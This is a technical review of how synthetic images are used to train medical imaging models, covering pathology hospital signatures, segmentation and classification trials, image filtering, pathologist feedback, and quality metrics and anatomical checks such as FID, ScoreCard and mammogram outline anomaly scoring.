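Differences in laboratories' stains, scanners and procedures leave patterns in slide images. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) call these patterns site-specific signatures in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. *Biased data, biased AI* tested how easily a network can detect them in 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with contributions from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on non-medical pictures identified the contributing institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from a network of the same design trained to classify cancers in TCGA. Learning to classify the cancers had evidently made the network more sensitive to where the slides came from.

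Larger networks have the same problem. A pathology foundation model is a network trained on a very large number of patches to turn any patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other models can use. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that their embeddings predicted the medical center more accurately than the cancer type. When a classifier built on them mistook one cancer for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the wrong cancer from the same center. Kömen, Dippel and Marienwald (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that medical center signatures remained after color standardization and dominated the distances between embeddings.

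A generator can copy a hospital's typical image colors along with the disease. Suppose a training set has 1,000 tumor patches, 80% of them from hospital A, and 9,000 healthy patches, 10% of them from hospital A. Of the patches with A's colors, 800 of 1,700 (47%) show tumor. The developer then adds 8,000 synthetic tumor patches with the same mix of colors. Now 7,200 of the 8,100 patches with A's colors (89%) show tumor, so a classifier can usually predict the label from color alone. Duplicating the real tumor patches would have the same effect, so the problem comes from the source data, and the synthetic images don't correct it.

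Hospital A's colors, unlike a generator fingerprint, appear in real patients' slides, so a model that relies on them raises false alarms at A and misses tumors elsewhere. It still scores well on any test set with the same mix of hospitals as its training data.

Developers can also use a generator to keep stain color from predicting the label. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) describes one that recolors real patches in the style of other laboratories while preserving the tissue structure. The study used slides from five medical centers. Recoloring removes the link between color and label if tumor and healthy patches end up appearing equally often in every center's colors.

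### Outlining nuclei and tissue

Outlining, or segmentation, suits synthetic images well because the generator can start from a mask of the nuclei and fill in the tissue around it. The mask then serves as the label. Kahaki, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation*, trained a standard network on real images from four public collections, then on the same images plus an equal number of synthetic ones:

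| Collection | Real training images | Dice, real only | Dice, real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoNuSeg | 16 | 0.779 | 0.791 |
| PanNuke | 827 | 0.836 | 0.838 |
| 2018 Data Science Bowl | 108 | 0.742 | 0.788 |
| TNBC (breast cancer) | 22 | 0.759 | 0.767 |

The median relative gain was about 1.3%, close to the 1.2% that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues found in their JMIR AI review. Outside MoNuSeg, the gains were not statistically significant. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so this was not an external test.

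The method, as described, may also have leaked test data into training. Kahaki and colleagues write that they generated synthetic images from the masks of the test images. If those images entered the training set, the network was trained on the same outlines it was later tested on. But they added 827 synthetic images for PanNuke, which equals the number of training images and exceeds the 775 test images, so they may have made the added images from other masks.

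The PixCell generator was trained on far more data, about 30 million patches from 69,184 slides. It generates variations of a real patch from that patch's embedding, and another version also takes a mask that controls where the cells lie. In *PixCell*, Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues (2025) trained a cell-outlining model on three parts of a colon tissue collection and tested it on two others. Adding synthetic patches to the training set raised pixel accuracy from 0.857 to 0.890 and Dice from 0.629 to 0.653.

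Yellapragada and colleagues made the synthetic patches from the embeddings of the test images, combined with masks from the training set. The model therefore trained on images that imitated the test images' appearance, so the test was not fully external. A hospital could reasonably do the same with its own unlabeled slides before using a model. The gain measures that kind of adaptation, and is little evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital whose slides the developer has never seen.

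One of the reported figures must also have been calculated on a different basis from the others. Intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, rose from 0.751 to 0.802. Dice can never be lower than IoU on the same masks, and an IoU of 0.751 corresponds to a Dice of about 0.858, not the reported 0.629.

Other recent gains are also small. In *GWDM* (2026), which used a five-class breast tissue dataset, 50,000 synthetic images raised one network's Dice from 0.738 to 0.745, and 10,000 raised another's from 0.719 to 0.730. A third network barely improved. *PathDiff* (2025) reports that performance on PanNuke rose with the amount of synthetic data but leveled off when the synthetic set was about 2.5 times the size of the real one.

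Synthetic images may be more useful when they target a known gap in the training data. *MSDM* (2025) generated images of columnar cells, which were rare in its data, and improved segmentation compared with training on real images alone. The generator reused existing masks, so someone first had to find and outline real examples of the rare cells. The synthetic images could vary the color and texture of those cells but added no new outlines.

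### Classifying tumors and cells

The clearest null result comes from a 2025 competition, MIDOG, in which entrants had to separate normal from atypical dividing cells. Atypical ones are linked to more aggressive tumors. Benito-Del-Valle, Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Is Synthetic Image Augmentation Useful for Imbalanced Classification Problems?*, had 9,408 normal and 1,741 atypical examples, and added 7,667 synthetic atypical ones to even out the classes. They trained two networks with and without the synthetic images on five different splits of the data:

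| Network | AUROC, real only | AUROC, real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, first trained on everyday photographs | 0.946 | 0.944 |
| Lunit, first trained on tissue images | 0.948 | 0.944 |

In the trial by Benito-Del-Valle and colleagues, synthetic images lowered AUROC slightly but fairly consistently, by about 0.003, with a drop in nine of the ten pairs of models. The team considers the differences probably not significant because they are smaller than the variation between splits. But both models in each pair were tested on the same split, which makes a small difference easier to detect. On a small preliminary test set with other tumor types, adding synthetic images made one network slightly worse and the other slightly better. The team entered the competition with networks trained only on real images.

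The team suggests that the synthetic cells differed from real ones in style or texture, and that the real examples were already sufficient. The design also allowed a shortcut, because more than 80% of the atypical training images were synthetic and none of the normal ones were. Any artifact left by the generator would therefore have predicted the label. The team had generated normal cells too, but dropped them after early tests. Restoring them in the same proportion would show whether such artifacts explain the result.

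*A Semantically Enhanced Generative Foundation Model Improves Pathological Image Synthesis* (Guan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents CRAFTS, which generates image patches from written descriptions, and reports gains that grew as more synthetic images were added. On BACH, a set of breast tissue images, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one synthetic image per real one to 50.1% with ten. With three other generators, performance leveled off or fell as the share of synthetic images increased. Pathologists also rated CRAFTS images as the best match for their descriptions, with a mean score of 3.27 out of 4, compared with 2.05 to 2.46 for the other generators. This fits the theory that mismatch between images and labels limits how much synthetic data a model can use.

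The classifiers were weak, though. Even with ten synthetic images per real one, they reached only 53.3% accuracy on a lung collection and 60.3% on a second breast collection. Models this inaccurate have plenty of room to improve by other means, such as better pretraining. In the MIDOG trial, where the real-only model was already strong, synthetic images added nothing. The real-only model was also strong in *Histopathological Assessment of Myocardial Ischemia-Reperfusion Injury Using Transformer-Based Artificial Intelligence*, a study of damaged heart tissue. Synthetic images raised its AUROC from 0.978 to 0.982, which was not significant, although two experts could not tell the synthetic patches from real ones.

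Synthetic patches have worked better as a replacement for real ones in pretraining. Yellapragada and colleagues trained one encoder, a network that produces embeddings, on a million real patches and another on a million PixCell variations of them. Averaged over four classification tasks, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class) was 71.7% with real patches and 71.6% with synthetic ones. The encoder trained on synthetic patches scored higher on two tasks and lower on the other two. Because PixCell generated every synthetic patch from a real one, this is evidence that it preserves most of what an encoder needs, but not that it can supply tissue the archive lacks.

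### Selecting images by confidence and typicality

In 2021, Xue, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Synthetic Augmentation with HistoGAN for Improved Histopathology Image Classification*, tested a quality filter on patches of the cervix, which a pathologist had labeled as normal or as one of three grades of precancer. Their GAN, HistoGAN, made four times as many patches as they needed. A classifier trained on the real patches then gave each synthetic patch a probability $p_i$ for every grade, and the filter measured its uncertainty by entropy:

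$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A patch with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.17, while one with 25% for each grade has 1.39. The filter kept the half with the lowest entropy. Of those, it kept the half whose features lay closest to the average real patch with the same label. The final set had one synthetic patch for every two real ones. An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, gave these results:

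| Training data | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.754 | 0.589 | 0.892 |
| With flipping and color changes | 0.766 | 0.623 | 0.891 |
| With unselected synthetic patches | 0.787 | 0.690 | 0.909 |
| With an earlier one-step filter | 0.808 | 0.639 | 0.912 |
| With the two-step filter | 0.821 | 0.671 | 0.917 |

Selection accounts for 3.4 points of the 6.7-point gain over real-only training that Xue and colleagues emphasize. Sensitivity was highest without selection, although they state that the two-step filter was best on every measure. The difference in sensitivity is small and may be due to chance. On a second task, finding cancer in lymph nodes with 10% of a public training set, selection raised accuracy from 0.920 to 0.937 and sensitivity from 0.898 to 0.916.

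Filtering synthetic images helped in the HistoGAN trial but not in Prakash and colleagues' chest X-ray trial. This may be because the HistoGAN study replaced every rejected patch, which kept the filtered and unfiltered sets the same size, while the chest X-ray filter left the classifier with fewer images.

The filter and the GAN were trained on the same real patches, so their errors may not be independent. Because distances between embeddings mostly reflect hospital signatures, a filter that keeps patches near the average may also favor the colors of whichever hospital supplied the most slides. The cervical patches all came from one center, so this problem could not appear in them.

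### Training on a pathologist's feedback

*Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) used an expert's judgment to change the generator itself. A diffusion model generated images of single bone marrow cells of 16 types. A pathologist marked 3,936 of the images as plausible or implausible, based on seven criteria such as cell size and the shape of the nucleus. The researchers trained a second network to predict these marks, then trained the generator further, giving more weight to its more plausible images.

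The share of plausible images rose from 21% to 75%. The starting figure is somewhat uncertain, because in the first round the pathologist had accepted about 38% of images from the same generator, before it was trained on feedback. The pathologist's standard had apparently become stricter, but the improvement is large from either starting figure.

Sun and colleagues then trained classifiers on 128 images of each cell type and tested them on real cells:

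| Training images | F1 |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, guided by an automatic classifier | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's feedback on synthetic images only | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's feedback plus real images with correct and wrong labels | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The automatic classifier made images more realistic but less varied. The share of real images that the synthetic set covered fell from 52.0% to 43.9%, whereas the pathologist's feedback raised it to 56.7%. However, the trial used synthetic images in place of real ones, and even the best synthetic set did worse than the real one. The trial did not show whether the improved images would benefit a model already trained on the real cells, or help at another hospital.

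Later work has not settled that question. In radiology, Prakash and colleagues used feedback from four radiologists to refine synthetic images, but saw no visible gain over unrefined ones. They collected fewer ratings than the bone marrow study, but this may not explain the difference, since a tenth of the pathologist's ratings was enough to improve the bone marrow classifier noticeably. The newer pancreatic study, *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images*, combines expert feedback with careful removal of uninformative patches. Its main result concerns the images' appearance, which experts rated as better than "OK".

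### From patches to patients

A better patch classifier does not necessarily give better diagnoses. Suppose a program flags a slide if any of its 1,000 patches looks cancerous. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per patch, and independent errors, it flags 63% of healthy slides. Halving the rate to 0.05% cuts that to 39%, though patch accuracy hardly changes. But on a slide with 500 cancerous patches, raising patch sensitivity from 80% to 85% changes nothing, because the program flags the slide either way.

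Only one of the trials of generated tissue images discussed here reports results for whole slides. In *Layout-Guided Controllable Pathology Image Generation with In-Context Diffusion Transformers*, Shou, Cao and colleagues (2026) doubled the training data for five TCGA cancer cohorts with synthetic images. Average accuracy rose from 85.9% to 88.2% in one slide classifier and from 88.3% to 90.4% in another. Training on synthetic images alone lowered it to 82.7% and 84.4%. The paper gives no margins of error for these accuracies, and the cohorts are fairly small. If a fifth of the 373 bladder cancer cases were used for testing, the 3.5-point gain in that cohort would amount to about three patients.

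The same paper's survival results are hard to accept as they stand. Shou and colleagues scored four survival models by the concordance index, which measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients will die first. For three of the four models, the reported gain from synthetic images is exactly 0.0233 in each of four cohorts and 0.0223 in the fifth. Separate training runs on different cancers would not normally agree to four decimal places. The classification gains vary from 0.8 to 3.7 points, but they also need independent confirmation. Slides from outside TCGA would be preferable for this, because networks can readily identify which hospital a TCGA slide came from.

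*Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples in developing acute myeloid leukemia*, the leukemia study mentioned earlier, is also close to patient-level diagnosis. Its three tasks were to distinguish two kinds of leukemia from healthy donors and from each other. But it tested replacing real images with synthetic ones, so its stable performance shows only that little was lost. None of these trials covers Gleason grading of prostate cancer, which depends on the pattern of glands across the tissue. So far, the only evidence that synthetic patches improve slide- or patient-level diagnosis comes from one unconfirmed trial.

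Slide-level augmentation can also be done with less computation than synthetic images require. Boutaj, Scalbert and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Latent Space Augmentation for Digital Pathology*, point out that altering every patch of a huge slide takes too much computation to be practical, so they generate altered embeddings instead of images. Their method helped most when training data were scarce. *SlideMix*, which shuffles real tissue, improved results in most settings across 20,523 slides. A slide-level trial of synthetic images should include such methods as baselines.

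### Which gates carry over from radiology

The with-and-without comparison applies directly to pathology, but it needs a stricter separation of hospitals. In radiology, the benefit has sometimes appeared only on outside data. *Weakly Conditioned Diffusion Model Augmentation for Prostate Segmentation* (2026) found no real change on its own MRI benchmark but a gain of 1.59 Dice points on an independent collection. Its filter for anatomical consistency neither helped nor harmed performance on the benchmark. Pathology has few clean tests of this kind, even though it needs them more because laboratories differ.

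Checks on body shape, such as the outline check for mammograms, transfer poorly to pathology because a patch of tumor can have almost any layout. The closest equivalents are rules about cells, such as the seven criteria for bone marrow, and a check that the nuclei in a synthetic patch match their positions in the mask.

Pathology also needs a gate for hospital signatures. A developer can train a classifier to recognize the source hospital of real patches, apply it to the synthetic ones, and compare the mix of apparent hospitals for each diagnosis. If 80% of the synthetic tumors but only 10% of the healthy patches resemble hospital A, the set should fail. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a benchmark that supports a similar check on the downstream model's encoder. The benchmark uses 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centers to measure whether biology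 or medical center influences the embeddings more.

A quality gate in pathology has to account for the number of patients in its test set. Patches from one patient share the same tumor, stain and scanner, so they provide much less information than the same number of patches from different people. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 patches, 200 from each of 50 patients. If the model's errors on two patches from the same patient have a correlation of 0.1, the set provides about as much information as 480 independent patches. A margin of error calculated as if all 10,000 were independent would be less than a quarter of the correct width.

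## Tests of quality metrics, scorecards and anatomical checks

A with-and-without trial requires several trained models and hundreds of patients with the disease. Scoring the synthetic images themselves requires only software and some real images for comparison. Of the 160 studies that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed, 101 reported an automated quality assessment and 50 included evidence from human readers. If the automated scores reliably predicted how synthetic images affect a downstream model, developers could skip most of the trial.

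### A stress test of standard metrics

In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested "no-reference" quality metrics, which developers need because a fully synthetic image has no original to compare it with pixel by pixel. They copied real brain scans, added one known type of flaw to the copies, and checked whether each metric's score got worse. Some of the scans were MRIs of brain tumors, and the others mostly showed the brain's arteries.

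FID and the related KID measure the distance between two sets of images. Precision is roughly the share of synthetic images that resemble some real image, and recall is the share of real images that resemble some synthetic one. The Vendi score measures variety within a set. The paper defines AuthPct in conflicting ways, but in the experiments the measure behaved like a check for copying.

Deo and colleagues also ran an existing segmentation network on every set of images to outline the tumors or arteries. Fully synthetic images have no known correct outline, so a second network estimated the Dice overlap from the image and the proposed outline. The researchers call this downstream performance but trained no model on the altered or synthetic images. The score measures how well an existing model segments the images, which may differ from how useful they are for training a new one.

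The results at the strongest setting of each flaw were:

| Flaw | FID and similar distances | Estimated Dice before | Estimated Dice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rician noise, the kind typical of MRI | Worse | 0.907 | 0.451 |
| Gaussian noise | Worse | 0.907 | 0.799 |
| Blurred tumor edges | Almost unchanged | 0.948 | 0.845 |
| Altered brightness inside tumors | Almost unchanged | 0.948 | 0.881 |
| 45% of images replaced by copies of training images | Better | 0.907 | 0.909 |
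| 45% of images duplicated within the set | Almost unchanged | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Rarest artery pattern removed | Better | 0.907 | 0.904 |
| 90% of images from one scanner | Worse | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| Unnatural contrast between gray and white matter | Worse | 0.907 | 0.908 |

The most worrying result for a diagnostic model concerns tumor edges. Blurring them cut the estimated Dice by 0.10 but left nearly every metric unchanged. FID summarizes features of whole images across the whole set, so an error in the few pixels at a tumor's edge has little effect on the score. Surgeons, radiotherapists and any model that learns to outline tumors rely on that edge.

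Copying real images was one of two flaws that improved the distance scores. A generator that reproduced the real comparison set exactly would have a perfect FID of 0 but add nothing new. AuthPct fell as the share of copies rose, so Deo and colleagues suggest reading the two metrics together and treating a better FID with a lower AuthPct as a sign of copying. Neither FID nor the Vendi score changed much when the synthetic set contained duplicates of its own images.

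The other flaw was the removal of every scan in which a small connecting artery at the base of the brain was absent on both sides, about 20% of the artery scans. This made the distances look better, although recall got worse, as it should. Deo and colleagues don't explain why the distances improved, but a simple example shows why FID penalizes lost cases so lightly. Suppose a feature averages 5 in 98% of real scans and 9 in the 2% that show a rare lesion, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Under the one-feature version of the formula, a generator that never draws the lesion has an FID of 0.012. A generator that reproduces both groups but shifts the feature by half a unit in every image has an FID of 0.25, about 20 times as high.

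The metrics changed when noise was added, but they were a poor guide to how much it harmed segmentation. FID rose strongly with both Gaussian and Rician noise, although heavy Rician noise harmed segmentation far more than heavy Gaussian noise. At the lowest noise level, Gaussian noise was more harmful, with an estimated Dice of 0.804 compared with 0.904 for Rician. The Inception Score, an older measure of quality and variety, tended to improve with a third kind of noise.

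### Segmentation scores have blind spots too

The estimated Dice hardly changed when images were copies, when an artery pattern was missing or when one scanner dominated. Deo and colleagues conclude that neither the metrics nor the segmentation task is sufficient alone. The test's design explains the stable Dice for copies and missing patterns. If a network outlines three artery patterns equally well, removing one leaves its average Dice unchanged. A model trained on the reduced set would never learn the missing pattern, so a stable Dice does not show that the omission is harmless.

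The same study then scored images from actual generators, including a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and rebuild images. On arteries, the estimated Dice was 0.91 for a diffusion model, 0.86 for the VAE and 0.67 for a GAN. On tumors, it was 0.78 for a diffusion model and 0.56 for a GAN. FID and similar distances placed all the generators far from the real images and separated them poorly. On several of these measures, the GAN scored better than the VAE, even though the segmentation network did much worse on the GAN's arteries.

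A developer who chose between those two by FID could have picked the less usable images. But a higher Dice score may not mean a better training set either. The diffusion model's 0.91 is about the same as the 0.907 for real scans, and a generator that produced only thick, clear arteries might score higher. The network that estimated Dice was also trained on real scans with deliberately spoiled outlines, so its accuracy on generated scans is uncertain.

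The controlled flaws are the stronger part of this study because each altered set differs from the original by a single change. They show that a good FID can't rule out wrong local anatomy, missing patients or copying. The comparison of generators covers only a few models, two collections and one kind of task, but its results agree with the earlier chest X-ray study, which found no significant correlation between realism and usefulness across 16 classifiers.

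### Seven criteria

FDA scientists have proposed replacing the single score with seven criteria, which Zamzmi and colleagues set out in their scorecard. Kahaki and colleagues implemented six of them in the ScoreCard toolkit of November 2026.

| Criterion | What it covers | How ScoreCard assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Match between the distributions of real and synthetic features | Three measures of similarity or distance |
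| Coverage | Share of the real variety that the synthetic images span | Overlap of the regions that the two sets occupy |
| Constraint | Respect for anatomical and other known limits | Constraint Violation Rate |
| Completeness | Presence of the information the intended use requires | Share of expected fields present or missing |
| Consistency | Stability of completeness across patient groups or over time | Differences between groups |
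| Comprehension | Clarity of the documentation | Checklist |
| Compliance | Adherence to regulations and institutional policies | Left to the data provider |

The comprehension checklist has six items: the source data, the generation process, whether someone else could reproduce it, ethics, intended uses and limits, and the characteristics of the data. The toolkit reports every criterion separately, so a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another.

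ScoreCard first converts each image into features. These can be simple, such as average brightness and texture, anatomical, such as the roundness of cell nuclei and the curvature of blood vessels, or embeddings from a large network. The choice of features determines which flaws the toolkit can detect. If a developer scores CT scans on brightness alone, a set with every tumor in the wrong organ could still score well. Kahaki and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown any one set of features to be sufficient for all types of scan or clinical task.

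### The Constraint Violation Rate

The Constraint Violation Rate (CVR) is the share of synthetic images that break at least one rule:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_N}{N}, \qquad v_i = \max(b_{i1}, \dots, b_{iK})$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $K$ is the number of rules, and $b_{ik}$ is 1 if image $i$ breaks rule $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Because the formula takes the maximum over the rules, an image counts once however many rules it breaks. Suppose a developer checks ten synthetic head scans against three rules. Scan 2 breaks rules A and B, scan 7 breaks rule A, and scan 9 breaks rule C. That makes four violations but only three faulty scans, so the CVR is 3/10, or 30%.

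A rule can in principle be a medical fact, such as a limit on skull shape, but the rules in ScoreCard's tissue example were mostly ranges taken from the real images. A patch could therefore "violate a constraint" just by being brighter than any patch in the reference set. About 1–5% of synthetic images fell outside the range on individual features, most often on brightness and color.

The overall CVR can be much higher than the rate for any one feature. If ten features each had a violation rate of 3%, and the violations were independent, 26% of images would break at least one rule. Adding a rule can raise the CVR but never lower it, so the CVRs of two data sets are comparable only if the developer checked both sets against the same rules.

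### Tissue, mammograms and head CT

Kahaki and colleagues tested the toolkit on three kinds of image. Of its three congruence measures, cosine similarity rises as two sets become more alike, while Jensen-Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance fall. Coverage is the overlap between the regions the real and synthetic sets occupy on a two-dimensional map of their features.

| Synthetic set | Cosine similarity | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Earth mover's distance | Coverage |
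|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, coarsely trained generator | 0.311 | 0.555 | 0.274 | 0.231 |
| Tissue, fine-tuned generator | 0.803 | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.650 |
| Mammograms, GAN trained on Vietnamese images | 0.784 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.410 |
| Mammograms, diffusion model trained on Swedish images | 0.902 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.758 |
| Simulated head CT with contrast agent | 0.032 | 0.956 | 0.346 | Low |

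On tissue images, the toolkit clearly separated a poorly trained generator from a better one. The better generator's good scores are partly due to the test design, because Kahaki and colleagues made 160 synthetic images from the nuclei masks of 16 real ones, then compared them with the same 16. Agreement with tissue from other patients would be more informative.

The tissue report also found that about 44% of the metadata values were missing from the synthetic set, compared with 12% in the real one, a problem no image metric could detect. Without patient age or sex, a developer can't check whether the set represents different groups fairly. The completeness score measures only whether a field has a value, so filling the blanks with invented ages would raise it, even though a wholly generated image has no patient with an age to record. A sound record would state whether each value came from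 a source patient or from the instructions given to the generator.

The toolkit compared the averages of the available patient ages across subgroups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle half of the averages ran from 0.14 to 0.64 in the synthetic set and from 0.18 to 0.55 in the real one. The two ranges largely overlapped, but the averages varied somewhat more between synthetic subgroups.

The mammogram scores are harder to interpret because the reference images came from a third country, the United States. Real Vietnamese mammograms might also differ from American ones, so the low coverage of the Vietnamese-trained GAN could reflect differences between the patients, flaws in the GAN, or both. Running the toolkit on the real Vietnamese and Swedish images would have helped separate these explanations.

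A few extreme images can also inflate coverage, because its regions are convex hulls, the smallest outlines without dents that enclose all the points. Extreme images can stretch the hull without filling it. For example, if the real images are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on a single feature, a synthetic set with 98 images at 5, one at 0 and one at 10 has perfect coverage. The extreme images could even be malformed.

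The poor result for head CT is mainly due to a difference in average brightness. All the simulated scans came from variants of a single digital head, while the 1,800 real scans came from machines by at least five manufacturers. Adjusting the simulated scanner settings might correct much of the difference in brightness. The result provides little evidence about whether the arteries had realistic shapes.

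Kahaki and colleagues set no pass mark for any of these measures, and they are still studying how the scores relate to downstream performance. Images from their tissue generator slightly improved the outlining of nuclei in the group's earlier trial, but one result isn't enough to tell which score, if any, predicted the gain. Researchers would need to train a separate model on each of many synthetic sets with different scores, then test the models on real patients.

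Until such results exist, a developer could set a provisional benchmark by scoring real scans from a second hospital against the same reference. A synthetic set with a coverage of 0.41 is missing a good deal of ordinary variation if the second hospital's scans reach 0.80, but is less alarming if they reach only 0.45.

### Finding misshapen breasts

Scores for a whole set don't tell a developer which images to remove. The Swedish-trained diffusion model had the best scores in the table, yet some of its mammograms show a breast with several nipples. Deshpande and colleagues, also at the FDA, developed a method that finds such images by the outline of the breast. It works in five steps:

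1. The program separates the breast from the dark background and traces its edge, leaving out the straight lines where the picture ends.
2. It follows the edge from top to bottom and calculates the direction from each point to the next. The change from one direction to the next shows how sharply the edge turns.
3. It divides the edge into 64 sections and adds up the turning in each. Large and small breasts both have 64 sections, which makes them comparable.
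4. It sorts the sections into 16 ranges, from slight to sharp turning, and uses the counts to describe the image. A normal outline turns sharply in one area, around the nipple, so additional sharp sections suggest an artifact.
5. An isolation forest, a standard tool for finding unusual data, compares those counts with the counts for real patients and gives the image an anomaly score.

The isolation forest consists of 100 decision trees, each built from a random sample of 256 real mammograms. Each tree repeatedly divides its sample at random points until every mammogram is alone. An ordinary outline takes many divisions to isolate because it has many close neighbors, while an odd one might be alone after three or four. The fewer divisions an image needs on average, the lower its score, and a negative score marks an outlier.

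The method requires no labeled artifacts and no information about the generator. To check that breast size wasn't driving the results, Deshpande and colleagues split the images into four size groups and scored each group separately. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the original in both data sets.

The diffusion model's worst images had local faults, such as extra or badly formed nipples and sharp angles at the chest wall, while in the GAN's worst images the whole breast was malformed. Only a small fraction of each model's images had highly abnormal scores.

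### How well the ranking matched human judgment

Three imaging scientists then compared the images by eye. For each data set, Deshpande and colleagues picked ten images from the most anomalous 1%, ten from the next 9% and ten from the remaining 90%. They showed each scientist all 435 possible pairs and asked which image had the more abnormal shape.

| Group by anomaly score | Chosen as more abnormal, diffusion set | Chosen as more abnormal, GAN set |
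|---|---|---|
| Most anomalous 1% | 66% | 68% |
| Next 9% | 47% | 43% |
| Remaining 90% | 37% | 39% |

Random choices would give 50% in every row. The top row could not have reached 100%, because in many pairs both images came from the same group. If readers guessed on those pairs and always chose the image from the more anomalous group on the rest, the top row would be about 84%.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the method and the readers averaged 0.45 for the diffusion set and 0.43 for the GAN set, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.55 for individual readers. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.45 means that the two rankings put about 72% of pairs of images in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Perfect agreement was unlikely because many of the 30 images looked equally normal.

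Deshpande and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 for detecting the images that readers considered abnormal. These figures probably overstate the method's performance in practice, because they come from 30 images per data set, a third of them from the most extreme 1%, while a working gate would mostly screen images between the extremes. The readers were not radiologists, and the researchers didn't examine whether the deformed images would harm a diagnostic model.

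The paper's estimate of time saved is also doubtful. It assumes that 5% of 10,000 images have artifacts, so a random sample of 100 would include five such images. It then takes the method to be 70% accurate and concludes that 70 of 100 flagged images would have artifacts, a 14-fold improvement. But the 70% is rounded up from readers' choices between paired images. Readers could choose an image in two-thirds of its pairs because it looked slightly odd next to the others, without considering it defective. Experts would have to judge flagged images one at a time to find the true proportion.

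When the method is used as an automatic filter, its results depend heavily on the cutoff the developer chooses. If 500 of 10,000 images are deformed, dropping the worst 1% removes at most 100 of them and leaves at least 4.0% of the remaining images deformed. Dropping the worst 10% could remove all 500, but would also discard at least 500 sound images. Neither cutoff would catch a correctly shaped breast with the wrong tissue inside it. Deshpande and colleagues are developing a separate method for that.

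### Rejecting rare but real anatomy

The main objection to these checks is that they can reject images that are unusual but anatomically possible. When Deshpande and colleagues ran their method on real mammograms, the images it ranked as most anomalous included some with skin folds, missing nipples, breasts only partly in view and outlines that surgical scars can cause. Many women with such scars have had breast cancer, and their risk of another cancer is above average. Removing every synthetic image that resembles theirs would make the training set less useful for patients who especially need an accurate model. Even an extra nipple, the most obvious artifact in synthetic mammograms, occurs in some real people.

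A simple range check has the same problem, and its severity depends on the number of real images behind the range. Suppose the limits are the lowest and highest values among $n$ real images. A new real image from the same population is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$, and it fails if it comes first or last:

$$P(\text{false rejection}) = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

With 16 reference images, as in the tissue example, a range based on one value per image would reject 12% of new real images if it checked a single feature and 71% if it checked ten independent features. With 1,800 reference images, these figures drop to 0.1% and 1.1%. A larger reference set therefore prevents most wrong rejections of ordinary cases, but it helps much less with rare ones. A finding that occurs in one patient in 5,000 will probably be missing from 1,800 scans, and the check may then reject every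 synthetic image that shows it correctly.

Deshpande and colleagues' method ranks images without labeling any of them defective, so users can choose a threshold that suits their purpose. They found that the typical artifacts in the most anomalous 1% of synthetic images did not appear in the patient data, so removing only that 1% would mostly remove images with genuine artifacts. The case for removing the next 9% is weaker, because some of the artifacts in those images resembled the most unusual real patients.

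Given the reply, the method is a good way to decide which images an expert should look at first. To use it for automatic rejection, a developer would also need to know how often it rejects unusual real patients. The developer could measure this by running the check on, say, 200 real mammograms from women with surgical scars and 200 from women without. If it flagged 60 of the first group and 2 of the second, the developer would know that the gate rejects women with scars more often, and could send such images to a person instead.

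Range checks can also pass images that are anatomically wrong. A synthetic chest X-ray might show a heart of normal adult size inside the rib cage of a small child. Each measurement is within the range for patients of all ages combined, so the image passes. Catching the error requires a rule that relates the measurements, such as a limit on the ratio of heart width to chest width.

### A statistical test for synthetic trial data

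Another approach is to test whether the real and synthetic sets differ by more than chance. In November 2026, Yulia Gel of Virginia Tech and colleagues published a test of this type in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It is meant to establish whether synthetic images could replace patient images in clinical trials of new imaging devices, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026). Gel's team tried it on real and synthetic mammograms, in a comparison involving different radiation doses. The announcement states that the tool "ensures" sufficient accuracy for clinical trials but gives no error rates to support that.

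The tool combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shapes by their connected parts and holes. In August, the program of JSM (2026), a statistics conference, listed Gel as co-author of a talk on comparing biomedical image distributions with "persistent homology". The published test probably uses the same technique or a closely related one.

Persistent homology can be pictured as lowering a brightness threshold over a mammogram. At first only the brightest specks are visible. As the threshold falls, more regions appear and existing ones merge. The program records the brightness at which each region appears and at which it merges into an older one. A region that appears at 200 and merges at 80 is a prominent structure, while one that appears at 200 and merges at 195 may be noise. A plot of these pairs, called a persistence diagram, summarizes the image's structure and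 doesn't depend on where the breast lies in the image.

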